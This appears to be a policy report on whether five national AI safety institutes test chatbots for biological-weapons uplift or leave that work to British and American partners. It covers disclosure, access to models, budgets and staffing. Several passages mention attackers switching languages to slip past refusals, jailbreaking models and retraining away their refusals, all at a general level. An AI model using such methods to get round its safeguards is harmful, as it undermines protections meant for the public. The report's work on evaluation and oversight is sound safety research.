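The institute's most direct contribution to biological testing is its July 2026 guidance on reporting evaluations. In it, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to be as open as they safely can. They should state their purpose and method clearly, as the Network's principles already call for, and also identify the exact model and settings and disclose any relationship with the developer.

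They should also give a confidence interval, the range of scores they would expect from other sets of similar questions. In the guidance's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a range of 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 may be no better. The same caution applies to Reflection AI's virology comparison, which has only 107 questions. Its margin of nine or ten points either way is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the six open-weight models.

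The department distinguishes three audiences for sensitive material. The public should learn enough to understand a result without learning how to misuse the model. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more under suitable controls, and developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. Evaluators who use a CBRN dataset should publish how they built and checked it, a general description, and perhaps some invented examples, but not the questions themselves. They should send jailbreak methods securely to the developer or to a trusted government body, such as a member of the Network.

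The guidance also recommends keeping a large part of any test private so that developers can't train their models on it. It suggests that the Network's members could hold the private questions and run the tests. This role would suit the Canadian institute even if another country's biologists wrote the questions.

These measures deal well with dangerous questions and methods, but much less well with dangerous findings. For example, an institute might discover that an open-weight model gives accurate help with a pathogen. The developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded. Publishing the result could direct attackers to the model, while withholding it would leave health authorities and DNA suppliers without a warning. The guidance asks for careful analysis before any disclosure but doesn't say who should decide or on what grounds.

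If the Canadian institute follows its own advice, it should normally publish at least a description of the method for any biological test it runs. The absence of such a description is only weak evidence that no test has taken place, because the guidance is recent and allows exceptions for safety.

### The 2026 strategy

In June 2026, Canada's new AI strategy, *AI for All*, added C$50 million to expand the institute. The money is for work on emerging risks, technical research and transparent model evaluations, according to Digital Watch's *Canada expands AI strategy with safety measures*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) also promises more capacity for evaluations. The institute could use some of this money to hire biologists, but no announced plan to do so was found.

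The strategy also commits the government to working with frontier AI companies and foreign partners against cyber and national security threats. This could give Canadian testers access to models before release, and biological misuse could count as a national security threat. But *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a consultation paper that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada published after the strategy, leaves biological weapons out of its overview of AI risks, which covers false content, fraud, cyberattacks, intimate images made without consent, biased decisions, job losses and environmental damage. The paper also reports that Canadians worry most about privacy, jobs, false information and the environment, which gives a government trying to win public trust a clear reason to address those concerns first.

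Some security experts think the strategy neglects graver dangers. In Réseau d'analyse stratégique's *Quels avantages ou risques en matière de sécurité avec l'IA?* (2026), a collection of expert opinions, Balkan Devlen of the Montreal Institute for Global Security argues that the strategy treats protecting Canadians as only a matter of privacy and online harms. He mentions AI-based biological weapons as one form of catastrophic misuse, and wants the government to treat such risks as security issues with a mandate and a budget. The collection's editors overstate the problem when they call the strategy silent on security, since it includes a promise to work with frontier companies. Devlen's complaint about the missing mandate is stronger, because the consultation paper's summary of the strategy names no organisation responsible for biological misuse.

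### Agreements with companies and other countries

The institute's best-documented foreign agreement is with Britain. In July 2025 Canada committed C$1 million to UK AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund worth C$29 million, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The four alignment grants in CIFAR's third round, which came from this partnership, concern how AI systems behave. The published accounts mention no exchange with UK AISI's chemical and biological team.

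Canada also has a memorandum with Australia on AI safety, but whether it covers biology is unconfirmed. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's page lists no bilateral agreement with US CAISI, but it also omits the British partnership, so an American agreement may still exist. In the Network's joint tests, Canada has mostly contributed translation and analysis.

In Canada, the institute has a memorandum with Cohere on safety research and testing, which may give it easier access to a developer than most of its counterparts have. But before the institute opened, Cohere's head of government affairs, Melika Carroll, told Hemmadi that start-ups would be more willing to submit products for tests of things their customers care about, such as privacy, security and bias.

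### Biosecurity elsewhere in the government

Canada has government biologists who understand dangerous pathogens. The Public Health Agency of Canada licenses laboratories that handle them and runs the National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg, and the defence department has its own researchers who study chemical and biological threats. The minister's briefing on the AI safety institute doesn't name any of these bodies as a partner.

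The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Risk Management for Dual-Use Potential in Life Science Research* (2026), written with the food inspection agency, helps scientists judge whether someone could misuse their work and decide how to reduce the danger. It lists the industry department, the institute's parent, among eight federal bodies that share oversight of dual-use risks. The institute could therefore reach the government's biosecurity specialists through its parent department, although the list doesn't show that it has done so. The guideline is about research with biological material, so it wouldn't normally cover a test of a chatbot's answers.

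Borrowing those specialists could be difficult. The Public Health Agency of Canada's *Evaluation of the Biosecurity Program 2019-2020 to 2024-2025* (2026) found limited biosecurity expertise in the agency, across the federal government and in life-science research generally. The programme had concentrated on preventing laboratory accidents, relied on temporary funding and had a backlog of pathogen risk assessments. If the AI safety institute used its new money to build a biological team, it would have to compete with the agency for the same few people.

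## France: a coordinating institute beside a biological threat office

France's AI safety institute, INESIA, and a French government office for biological threats report to the same secretariat, but no public link between them was found. INESIA brings together four existing bodies that specialise in computing, measurement and digital regulation. Its programme for 2026 and 2027 deals mostly with cybersecurity, AI-generated content and help for regulators, and no published biological evaluation by INESIA was found. Unlike the other four countries, France has the European Union's AI Office as a partner, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models and has commissioned research on CBRN risk.

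### Four members and two supervisors

INESIA opened on 31 January 2025, shortly before France hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The government chose to bring existing organisations together "without creating a new legal structure", according to the announcement in Decideo's *Le Gouvernement annonce la création de l’Institut national pour l’évaluation*. There are four members:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
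- Inria, the national research institute for computer science
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government unit that advises on the regulation of digital services

LNE (2025) gives the same list. The laboratory has measured the performance of AI systems for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations in areas including language, images and robots.

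Two government bodies steer the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE). LeMagIT's *INESIA* (2025) explains that this follows existing lines of command, since ANSSI already belongs to the SGDSN and the DGE handles PEReN's administration and finances. The article notes that INESIA has no legal status and will mainly give advice. It therefore can't order a company to hand over a model.

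The arrangement gave France experienced engineers from the first day. LNE and Inria had already agreed, a few days after the Seoul summit in May 2024, on a joint programme to develop AI tests and the computing facilities to run them. But none of the four members is a health agency or a defence laboratory. Inria does some research in computational biology, which could help with tasks for AI agents, but that is very different from knowing how past weapons programmes worked or what mistakes beginners make when working with a virus.

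INESIA could bring in such people without much trouble. It already works with outside bodies, including the defence ministry's AI agency, on particular projects. The government also gave it a suitable mandate, because one of its three fields of work is analysing systemic risks to national security. The other two are supporting regulation and evaluating models' performance and reliability.

### Eleven projects

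INESIA adopted its first roadmap about a year after it opened. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026) describes 11 projects in three groups, with additional shared work on infrastructure and research.

Four of the projects support regulation. INESIA will supply evaluation tools to the 16 or more national authorities that enforce the EU's AI Act in France, and the DGE will hold quarterly meetings about changes in how the Act is applied. ANSSI and PEReN will build an open-source library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, with help from Viginum, the agency that watches for foreign interference online. ANSSI also leads SEPIA, an AI product security project that catalogues known attacks and develops tests for outside auditors to run.

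Cybersecurity was a priority for these bodies from the start. In February 2025 ANSSI presented an analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems and listed Inria, LNE and PEReN among the organisations involved. Protecting an AI system from attackers is a different problem from preventing biological misuse, in which the attacker wants the system to work well.

Biology would fit best in the second group of projects, on systemic risks. INESIA's members plan to identify the most useful research, assess ways of reducing the risks and build test datasets. They will do the same for AI agents and also want to strengthen France's position in the Network. The aim is to counterbalance AI companies' analyses of their own models. LeMagIT adds that for the most serious risks, such as offensive hacking and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats, outsiders generally have to rely on the companies'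 opinions.

That sentence is the journalist's explanation of why the project matters. It doesn't quote the roadmap, so it isn't evidence that INESIA plans to test for biological misuse. What the roadmap says about biology is unconfirmed. The claim is also a little too sweeping, given the British tests and SecureBio's benchmarks, but it fairly describes France, where no independent biological results seem to be public.

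INESIA's infrastructure strand is meant to produce datasets, testing scripts and model rankings, largely as open-source material. Open release makes sense for a library of fake images, but if INESIA builds a biological dataset, it would be unwise to publish detailed questions about weapons, which the Canadian institute advises evaluators to withhold. INESIA would need a closed store for these questions, and the SGDSN, which routinely handles defence secrets, would be an obvious host.

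The third group consists of open competitions on specific evaluation tasks, with the details still to be settled. LeMagIT found no public deadlines for the most important results in any of the groups. INESIA never promised a biological test, so it has not missed a deadline for one.

France's contributions to the Network have followed similar priorities. It supplied a hacking benchmark and some of the agent tasks for the joint tests, and it backed the Network's research agenda on synthetic content (Réseau international des instituts pour la sécurité de l'IA, 2025).

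LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reports that Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems in October 2026. The new programme has the same name as the one Inria and LNE agreed on in 2024. It is unconfirmed whether the new programme covers biology.

Inria's head, Bruno Sportisse, sees access to models as another obstacle. Alliancy's *Bruno Sportisse* reports him as saying that evaluation will remain a utopia if developers refuse to share information such as their models' parameters. He thinks France needs its own test benches, because developers will only see a point in talking to evaluators who have something to offer. When a journalist asked which criteria to use, he referred to the International AI Safety Report.

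His argument applies fairly strongly to biology. The leading companies already run SecureBio's tests or similar ones, so a French institute that repeated them would tell the companies little. A new test based on French knowledge of real threats would interest them much more, but France would need biologists and threat analysts to write it.

### The office down the corridor

The SGDSN already has a unit that analyses the risks from biological agents, chemical agents and explosives. Nils Braun, who works in the unit, wrote an invited review of biological risks for the French Academy of Sciences' biology journal. The review is the best public guide to how the unit's staff think about dangerous research.

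Braun's (2025) review in *Revue des enjeux de sûreté, de sécurité et de dualité* mentions AI only in the abstract, as a force behind the rapid growth of synthetic biology, sequencing and the huge amounts of data they produce. It doesn't discuss chatbots, biological design tools, model testing or INESIA. The review is about laboratory safety, so these omissions don't mean that Braun's unit ignores AI. But it is evidence only of French expertise in biosecurity, not in how AI changes it.

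Braun distinguishes three dangers: accidents, malicious acts, and legitimate research whose results could help an attacker. (French terms can mislead an English reader here. *Biosécurité* refers to the prevention of accidents, which English speakers call biosafety, while *biosûreté* refers to protection against theft and attack.) France has four main sets of rules against malicious acts:

- **Restricted zones.** Laboratories with sensitive knowledge can be required to limit certain areas to authorised people. Officials consider whether someone could use the research for terrorism or weapons of mass destruction, among other risks.
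- **Export licences.** Anyone who wants to export listed goods or know-how with both civilian and military uses must apply to an office in the industry ministry, and several ministries examine the request.
- **Controls on microbes and toxins.** For the most dangerous agents, each person needs individual authorisation, the laboratory must keep constant track of its stocks, and inspectors from the medicines agency check both.
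- **Protection of vital organisations.** More than 300 public and private operators in 12 sectors must guard against sabotage and cyberattacks, including those the country would need in a biological emergency.

Most of these rules control places, materials and equipment, so they don't reach someone at home who asks a chatbot for help. They still make that person's project harder, because even good advice is of limited use without the agent or the tools. Hong and colleagues' trial left open how much such obstacles would slow a novice with a capable model.

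The third danger, research with harmful uses, is closer to the problem of AI because it spreads through knowledge rather than physical samples. France has no specific regulation for it, but a national advisory council on biosecurity, the CNCB, examines such research and proposes ways to limit the risk. Half its members are scientists and half are officials. Braun credits its creation largely to three researchers, Patrice Binder, Patrick Berche and Henri Korn, who published a book on biological threats in 2008.

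The council asks whether research could reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could use directly against public health, farming, the environment or national security. Braun sees the risk arising when scientists communicate their results in an article, poster or seminar, and information cannot be withdrawn once it is public. He also warns against too much caution, because stopping a line of research can sometimes do more damage than a malicious person exploiting it.

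This reasoning also applies well to open-weight models, whose release is as hard to reverse as a publication. The council's definition includes technologies, so it could arguably cover an AI tool for designing proteins. It fits a general chatbot less well, since the developers aren't doing biological research. The council could also advise INESIA on how much of a biological evaluation to publish, a decision much like those it already makes about journal articles, though Braun describes no such role for it.

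A brief news search found no link between Braun's unit and INESIA. This is weak evidence either way, because any joint work would probably be confidential and two groups under one secretariat can cooperate without a formal agreement. The SGDSN also prepares the president's defence councils, including one devoted entirely to AI on 14 October 2026, according to Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*. It is therefore well placed to bring biologists and AI testers together, whereas Canada would have to arrange this between separate departments.

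### Brussels as a third partner

The AI Act makes the European Commission's AI Office responsible for supervising general-purpose models and sets the strictest duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice sets out how their developers can comply and lists CBRN among the risks they should assess. Article 92 of the Act allows the Commission to request access to a model to evaluate it, whereas South Korea's institute depends on companies to invite it.

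The AI Office has hired the American non-profit FAR.AI to lead its research on CBRN risk modelling. We could not confirm the value of the contract or how far the work has progressed.

So the European route relies partly on American experts, but this is different from relying on the American government. As the customer, the Commission can decide what to ask, and it should be able to use the answers when it enforces European law. A foreign government's laboratory decides what to share and can stop sharing it.

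France was reminded of this in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, for national security reasons, to keep all foreign nationals from using its most advanced model, Mythos. The company took the model offline until the order was lifted at the end of the month, as Boursorama's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* recounts. Any French tester working on Mythos at the time would presumably have had to stop. The AI Act might not have helped, because a regulator in Brussels can do little with a model that its developer has withdrawn. But normally a company that wants to sell across the European Union has a strong reason to cooperate with the AI Office and a much weaker one to cooperate with INESIA.

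It is unconfirmed whether any French agreement with UK AISI or US CAISI covers biological testing. According to LeMagIT, Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, met the American companies Anthropic and Scale AI, among others, while in San Francisco for the Network's launch in November 2024, and said she had discussed their safety practices with them.

On 17 July 2026, France and Germany agreed to have the bodies they use to evaluate advanced models work together more closely, and to help build up the AI Office's expertise. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* (2026) names INESIA, the SGDSN and the DGE for France and the German AI Safety and Security Institute for Germany. The SGDSN's involvement could lead to joint work on biological threats, but the declaration named no projects and no budget.

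### Mistral and what is left to Paris

The AI Office can handle only part of the problem for France, because national security remains the responsibility of each member state. The French government would have to supply its own intelligence about who might attempt an attack, and decide what police, hospitals and laboratories should do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The Act's strictest duties apply to models that pose a systemic risk, which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A smaller model that was unusually capable in biology could fall outside those duties unless the Commission designated it.

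Mistral, the leading French developer, is based in Paris and publishes many open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, ranks AI companies twice a year on how they manage risk, and in summer 2026 it placed Mistral last of nine. Boursorama reports that a panel of seven researchers and governance specialists judged the companies on public data and information the companies provided. Mistral hadn't answered the questionnaire, which probably lowered its score. The ranking covers company practices and doesn't show that Mistral's models contain more virology knowledge than other developers' models.

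Mistral replied that the method suits closed models and penalises open-weight ones, whose business customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It also said it complies with the AI Act. The point about customers is a poor answer on biological weapons, because an attacker who downloads a model won't add any controls, though it is reasonable for a bank or an insurer. Openness also doesn't fully explain Mistral's low rank, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai publish many open-weight models too and all ranked higher.

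It makes sense for INESIA to start with these models, because it needs nobody's permission to test them and the Network has already tested Mistral Large on hacking and on safeguards in different languages. If SecureBio agreed to share its questions, LNE's engineers could probably run them within weeks, but they would need help from Braun's unit or a similar group to decide what a high score meant for France.

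Testing before release would be far more useful, but INESIA would need Mistral's consent. It might find Mistral easier to approach than a company in California. However, it would also have a conflict of interest, because the DGE, which helps steer the institute, exists to promote French business, and a bad result would embarrass the country's best-known AI company. The AI Office may therefore be a more credible judge of Mistral.

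## Own expertise or reliance on American and British partners

We found no biological evaluation published by any of the five institutes as of November 2026. The institutes differ in how close their work has come to biological misuse and in whom they could ask for help.

| Country | Does its mandate or guidance name biology? | Published biological test | Biological expertise on staff | Models it can reach | Partners, and who brings the biology |
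|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes, the mandate gives chemical and biological weapons as an example | None found | No biologist identified, no biology unit | 42 models tested by August 2026, all after release | American laboratories, State Department and US CAISI; the Americans bring it |
| Japan | One CBRN item in the evaluation guide | None found | No biologist identified; the affiliated institute RIKEN employs many | Open-weight and public versions; no pre-release access announced | Anthropic, on evaluation in general; nobody visibly brings biology |
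| Singapore | Not in the institute's stated areas of work | None found | No biologist identified | Open-weight models; agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic may add others | The Network, on languages and agents; nobody visibly brings biology |
| Canada | Not in the mandate; guidance on sharing test data covers CBRN | None found | No biologist identified | Open-weight and public versions; a memorandum with Cohere may add others | UK AISI, on alignment; nobody visibly brings biology |
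| France | The mandate covers national security risks; whether the roadmap names biology is unconfirmed | None found | None of the four members specialises in pathogens; a separate state office does | Open-weight and public versions; the EU's AI Office can request others | The AI Office, which hired an American non-profit for CBRN work |

### Why the five differ

South Korea began working on biological misuse through its security partnership with the United States, and its institute's staff were meeting American weapons scientists nine months after the institute opened. Japan wrote general guidance because most of its companies buy AI models rather than build them, and those companies worry most about leaks and false information. Singapore specialised in languages and AI agents, where a small institute could lead. Canada gave more than half of its institute's first budget to a research charity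 that funds scientists' own proposals, so that money would go to biology only if a scientist applied to study it. France assembled its institute from existing state bodies and supervises large models jointly with the European Union.

All five institutes grew out of organisations for computing, industry or digital policy, which helps to explain why biologists are hard to find in them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because UK AISI belongs to a science and technology ministry and still recruited virologists and, according to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, weapons inspectors. Britain had decided from the outset to look for catastrophic risks and paid for the people to do it.

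### Deferring to a partner, or not working on the subject

An institute defers to a partner if it deliberately leaves a task to that partner and then uses the results. By this standard, there is little public evidence that these institutes defer to partners on biology. South Korea relied on American teachers, but it was learning to run its own evaluations. France comes closer, but it relies on the EU, whose law gives the AI Office the job of supervising the most powerful general-purpose models. France remains responsible for its own national security.

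We found no published agreement under which Japan, Singapore or Canada leaves biological testing to Britain or the United States. Their institutes may receive British findings in confidence. They may also have judged other risks more urgent, or never discussed the matter. Outsiders can't tell which from the lack of a published agreement.

In an emergency, such as a developer publishing a model that gave good advice on growing a pathogen, an institute that had deferred to UK AISI would know whom to call and what it was entitled to ask, whereas one that had merely worked on other things would have to start negotiating.

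Canada's position could soon become clearer. It renewed its AI security partnership with Britain on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). It is unconfirmed whether the partnership covers biological misuse.

### What the two partners have

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million in funding per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. The New York Times put total government backing at £360 million in spring 2026, and the government promised a further £120 million that October.

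US CAISI is much smaller. In a letter, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) put its allocation at $10 million, out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, NIST. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to do the work the government has assigned it. No current staff count was found. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

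US CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased. On that date, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so refusals don't hide the answers the models could give. Specialists from other parts of the government can join the tests.

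Money explains less of the gap than one might expect. Canada's institute started with C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year, not far below the American figure. But it lacks a group of companies that hand over unreleased models and an established arrangement for bringing in government weapons scientists.

### Access to models in 2026

Britain had better access to American models than other US allies did. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, according to the New York Times. The institute published findings within six days. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it had also been one of a handful of organisations to get both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

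Canada's cyber security centre received access to Anthropic's Mythos in June to look for weaknesses in the country's own systems. Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026) doesn't mention the safety institute. Permission to use a model for cyber defence doesn't necessarily include permission to test whether it would help an attacker with a biological virus.

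Access then became less certain for everyone outside the United States. In June, the US government issued an order against foreign use of Mythos after officials learned of a way around its safeguards. OpenAI also limited the first release of a new model to the United States that month, according to AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026).

The June restriction ended within weeks, but on 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the company had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing. The omission matters for biology in particular. Anthropic promoted Mythos 5.1 as its most advanced model for the life sciences as well as for cybersecurity, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала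 Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a summary of a Financial Times report. At about the same time, UK AISI still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had finished reviewing them. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports, citing the Telegraph, that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the interruption lasted 17 days and notes that UK AISI has no legal power to obtain a model and depends on the developers' goodwill.

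By then AI agents had attacked outside organisations in several widely reported incidents. Anthropic gave no reason for withholding Mythos 5.1, so the timing alone doesn't show that these incidents influenced its decision. The June order had a different trigger.

UK AISI was soon testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, drew the lesson that a country relying on someone else's technology must "be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

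The five other institutes lost little in these months because they had little to begin with, and Singapore gained an agreement with Anthropic in October. But any of them that planned to rely on British results learned that Britain's access to models can depend on a decision by the US government.

### What creates dependence

Institutes depend on American and British partners for biology for several reasons, some of which they could address much more easily than others. Software is the easiest, because UK AISI gives away Inspect, its testing framework, and several national institutes already use it. Hiring biologists is harder but possible, since all five countries have universities and health agencies that train them.

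The five institutes have little control over their access to closed models. Most of the leading developers are American, and none of the institutes can order them to provide unreleased systems. The European Commission can request access under the AI Act, but this power is of little use once a developer has withdrawn its model.

Knowledge of real threats may be the hardest thing to replace. It comes from old weapons programmes, intelligence on hostile groups and laboratories allowed to handle dangerous agents. The secretariat that helps steer France's INESIA has some of this knowledge, and South Korea's defence research agency may have some too. An institute without such a source can still measure what a model knows, but it has to guess which knowledge an attacker is missing.

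### What partners can't easily share

A biological test set is hard to share, even with a close partner. It contains dangerous answers, and anyone who reads the questions can learn where its writers think an attacker would get stuck. If the questions leak into training data, the owner will have to write a new set.

If partners shared only the scores, the borrower could not check them. In the Network's pilot, for example, nobody could have traced Singapore's scoring error from the final numbers alone. A more useful compromise would let a few cleared visitors inspect the questions on the owner's premises, or let the borrower supply the model and watch the owner run the test.

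Threat intelligence is subject to tighter rules. Agencies normally share it on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. Canada has an advantage because it belongs to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain. But an agency in Ottawa that receives a secret assessment can't freely share it with a university researcher who has a safety grant.

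The clearest recent American rules concern hacking. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A similar process for biology would presumably be at least as strict. US CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, but its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, and foreign partners may never learn of these tests.

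The New York Times reports that UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. These may or may not include an ally's health ministry.

### The case for relying on partners

Experts who understand both AI and biological weapons are rare. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared four early studies of whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. Three of them, by the research organisation RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic, had used the same consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. If some of the richest organisations in the field were sharing one supplier, five more governments would have trouble finding staff. Even the US government struggles to keep such experts. For example, Steph Guerra, a biologist who built up its capacity to evaluate models at NIST, now works for RAND (2026).

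Depending on so few people is also risky, because they can move, fall out of favour or be busy with their own government's models. A country doesn't need rare experts for every task. An ordinary virologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice is sound, even if only a weapons specialist can judge how much it would help a terrorist.

Cost is another reason to rely on partners. The Center for Health Security warned that running dozens of biological evaluations would be hard to sustain even for the United States, and advised US CAISI to concentrate on pandemic-level risks. A model's knowledge of virology is the same whether someone measures it in London or Seoul, so five more governments could spend a lot of money to get the same result. This argument is strong for closed American models if the partner shares its findings, but much weaker if the partner publishes nothing, as is now the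 case with US CAISI, or never tested the model.

The test material is itself dangerous. Each new institute that holds detailed questions, model answers and records of successful attacks is another place from which they could leak, and small institutes are likely to have weaker security than an intelligence agency. This risk applies mainly to tests that contain expert answers. An institute can hire a biologist, study models' refusals and grade their replies in a secure room without building a large archive of such material.

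The last argument for restraint is that the risk may not justify the effort. Peppin and colleagues found that existing studies were often speculative or poorly documented. In one early study, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots. The study concluded that the models could spread dangerous knowledge widely, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. RAND's study with 45 participants and OpenAI's with 100 did include such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but didn't give enough detail for others to judge the result.

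Peppin and colleagues also stressed that getting information is only an early step. An attacker still needs materials, laboratory skills and a way to release the agent, and no study they knew of had linked better information to success in those later steps. They recommended examining the whole chain from information to release and paying more attention to specialised biological tools. A government that accepts this argument might reasonably fund the screening of DNA orders instead of chatbot testing.

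Their review is now a poor guide to what current models can do, because the studies it covered tested models of the GPT-4 generation, and later ones have done far better on written tasks. Its point about laboratory work holds up better, since the large American trial of 2025 detected no clear benefit there. Several of its authors worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell AI models. That doesn't make the reasoning wrong, and most of the others came from universities and research institutes, but Canada and France should notice that their own leading developers had a stake in the answer.

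Disputed evidence is also a weak reason to do no research, because someone has to develop the better threat models and run the better experiments that Peppin and colleagues asked for.

### The case for building expertise at home

Partners change their priorities. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the center then changed its name again.

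The new names of the British and American bodies are weaker evidence about their work on biology than they seem. The British change came with a narrower focus on serious risks, which probably helped the biological work. The American centre's main job stayed largely the same after its first renaming, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. After the second renaming, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the centre will focus on.

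The way the American centre now works gives an ally better reasons to worry. The Associated Press reports that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics fear political interference in its findings. Its mandate also includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If US CAISI found an American model dangerous, a foreign regulator might want to restrict that model, but the centre would be under instructions to resist restrictions it considered unnecessary.

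Defenders of reliance can answer that the British and American institutes have kept biology among their priorities through changes of government and name, which the other five have not done. A small national team could lose its budget just as easily. But a government at least decides whether to cut its own team, while a partner could drop the work without consulting or telling it.

Language is a second reason to build domestic expertise, since Britain and the United States have little incentive to test biological safeguards in Korean, Malay or Japanese. Gaps in those languages can matter even when English is well protected, because an attacker who is refused in English may try another language to get past the filter. If English is poorly protected, safeguards in other languages add little, since a determined attacker can get the same knowledge from the model by writing in English or using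 a translation tool.

The most persuasive reason for a country to build its own expertise is that its partners don't have to test every model it cares about. Mistral, Kakao, Cohere and the developers in Japan's GENIAC programme matter more to their own governments than to the British or American governments. At a White House meeting with AI companies in August 2026, participants discussed pre-release tests of hacking ability that would leave out open-weight models, according to Money Today. A partner may still choose to test such models, as US CAISI has done with those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. But CAISI is interested in these models partly because of competition with China, and a mid-sized Korean or French model might not attract the same attention.

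Such models may also be too weak to add any risk, since an attacker gains nothing new from them if a better Chinese or American model is already free to download. This will often be true, but someone has to compare the models to check, because one trained on specialist biological data could be dangerous even if it is unimpressive at everything else.

On balance, these institutes have little reason to copy UK AISI and even less to go without biologists. It makes sense for governments to work together on large laboratory trials and secret threat assessments, but each still needs a few people of its own who can read a partner's report critically, test domestic models and judge their replies in the national language. It also needs these people after testing ends, because a foreign institute can't run another country's hospitals or laboratory inspections. RAND's strategy for biological defence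 has nine layers because any single one can fail.

### What a small institute could test alone

Suppose a developer in one of the five countries plans to publish the weights of a new chatbot. The national institute has 30 staff, including good engineers but no biologist. It should ask for the model before release, while the developer can still hold back the weights.

The engineers can set up the model in Inspect and run public multiple-choice biology tests within days. These tests can help rule out danger, since a model that fails basic questions is unlikely to guide anyone through work with a virus. A high score is weak evidence of danger because most capable models now do well.

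Next, the institute can run the same tests on existing open-weight models. If the new model does clearly worse on biology, reasoning and tasks for AI agents, its release probably adds little to what an attacker could already download. The engineers should ask the developer what biological data went into training, since that data could make the general comparison misleading.

An institute's staff can also test a model's safeguards. They could write 100 plainly harmful requests in the national language, without any technical detail, and mix them with harmless questions about biology. Even if the model refused all 100, the share of similar requests it would answer could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Engineers could then try known jailbreaks and measure how much retraining it takes to remove the refusals.

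An institute would learn more from the Virology Capabilities Test, but it would need SecureBio's permission to use it. If the model scored 45% on the 107 text-only questions, the margin of error would be about nine points either way. The model would be well above the human experts, who scored a little over 20%, but hard to distinguish from the open-weight models that scored between 50% and 56%. The institute could fairly report that the model has a great deal of virology knowledge and is probably no better than competing models.

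The engineers would need help with the rest. They couldn't tell whether the answers they obtained through jailbreaks were accurate. They couldn't design a realistic biological task for an agent, or say which of the model's abilities would matter to the groups that the country's security services worry about. They could recruit 20 novices for a desk exercise, with a comparison group using only the internet, but they would have nobody to write the marking scheme, and they couldn't run a laboratory trial.

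An institute could get some of that help at home by borrowing one or two virologists from a health agency to grade the answers and check the agent tasks. If their findings were alarming, the institute could send UK AISI the model and a specific question, which a busy partner is more likely to answer than a general request for help.
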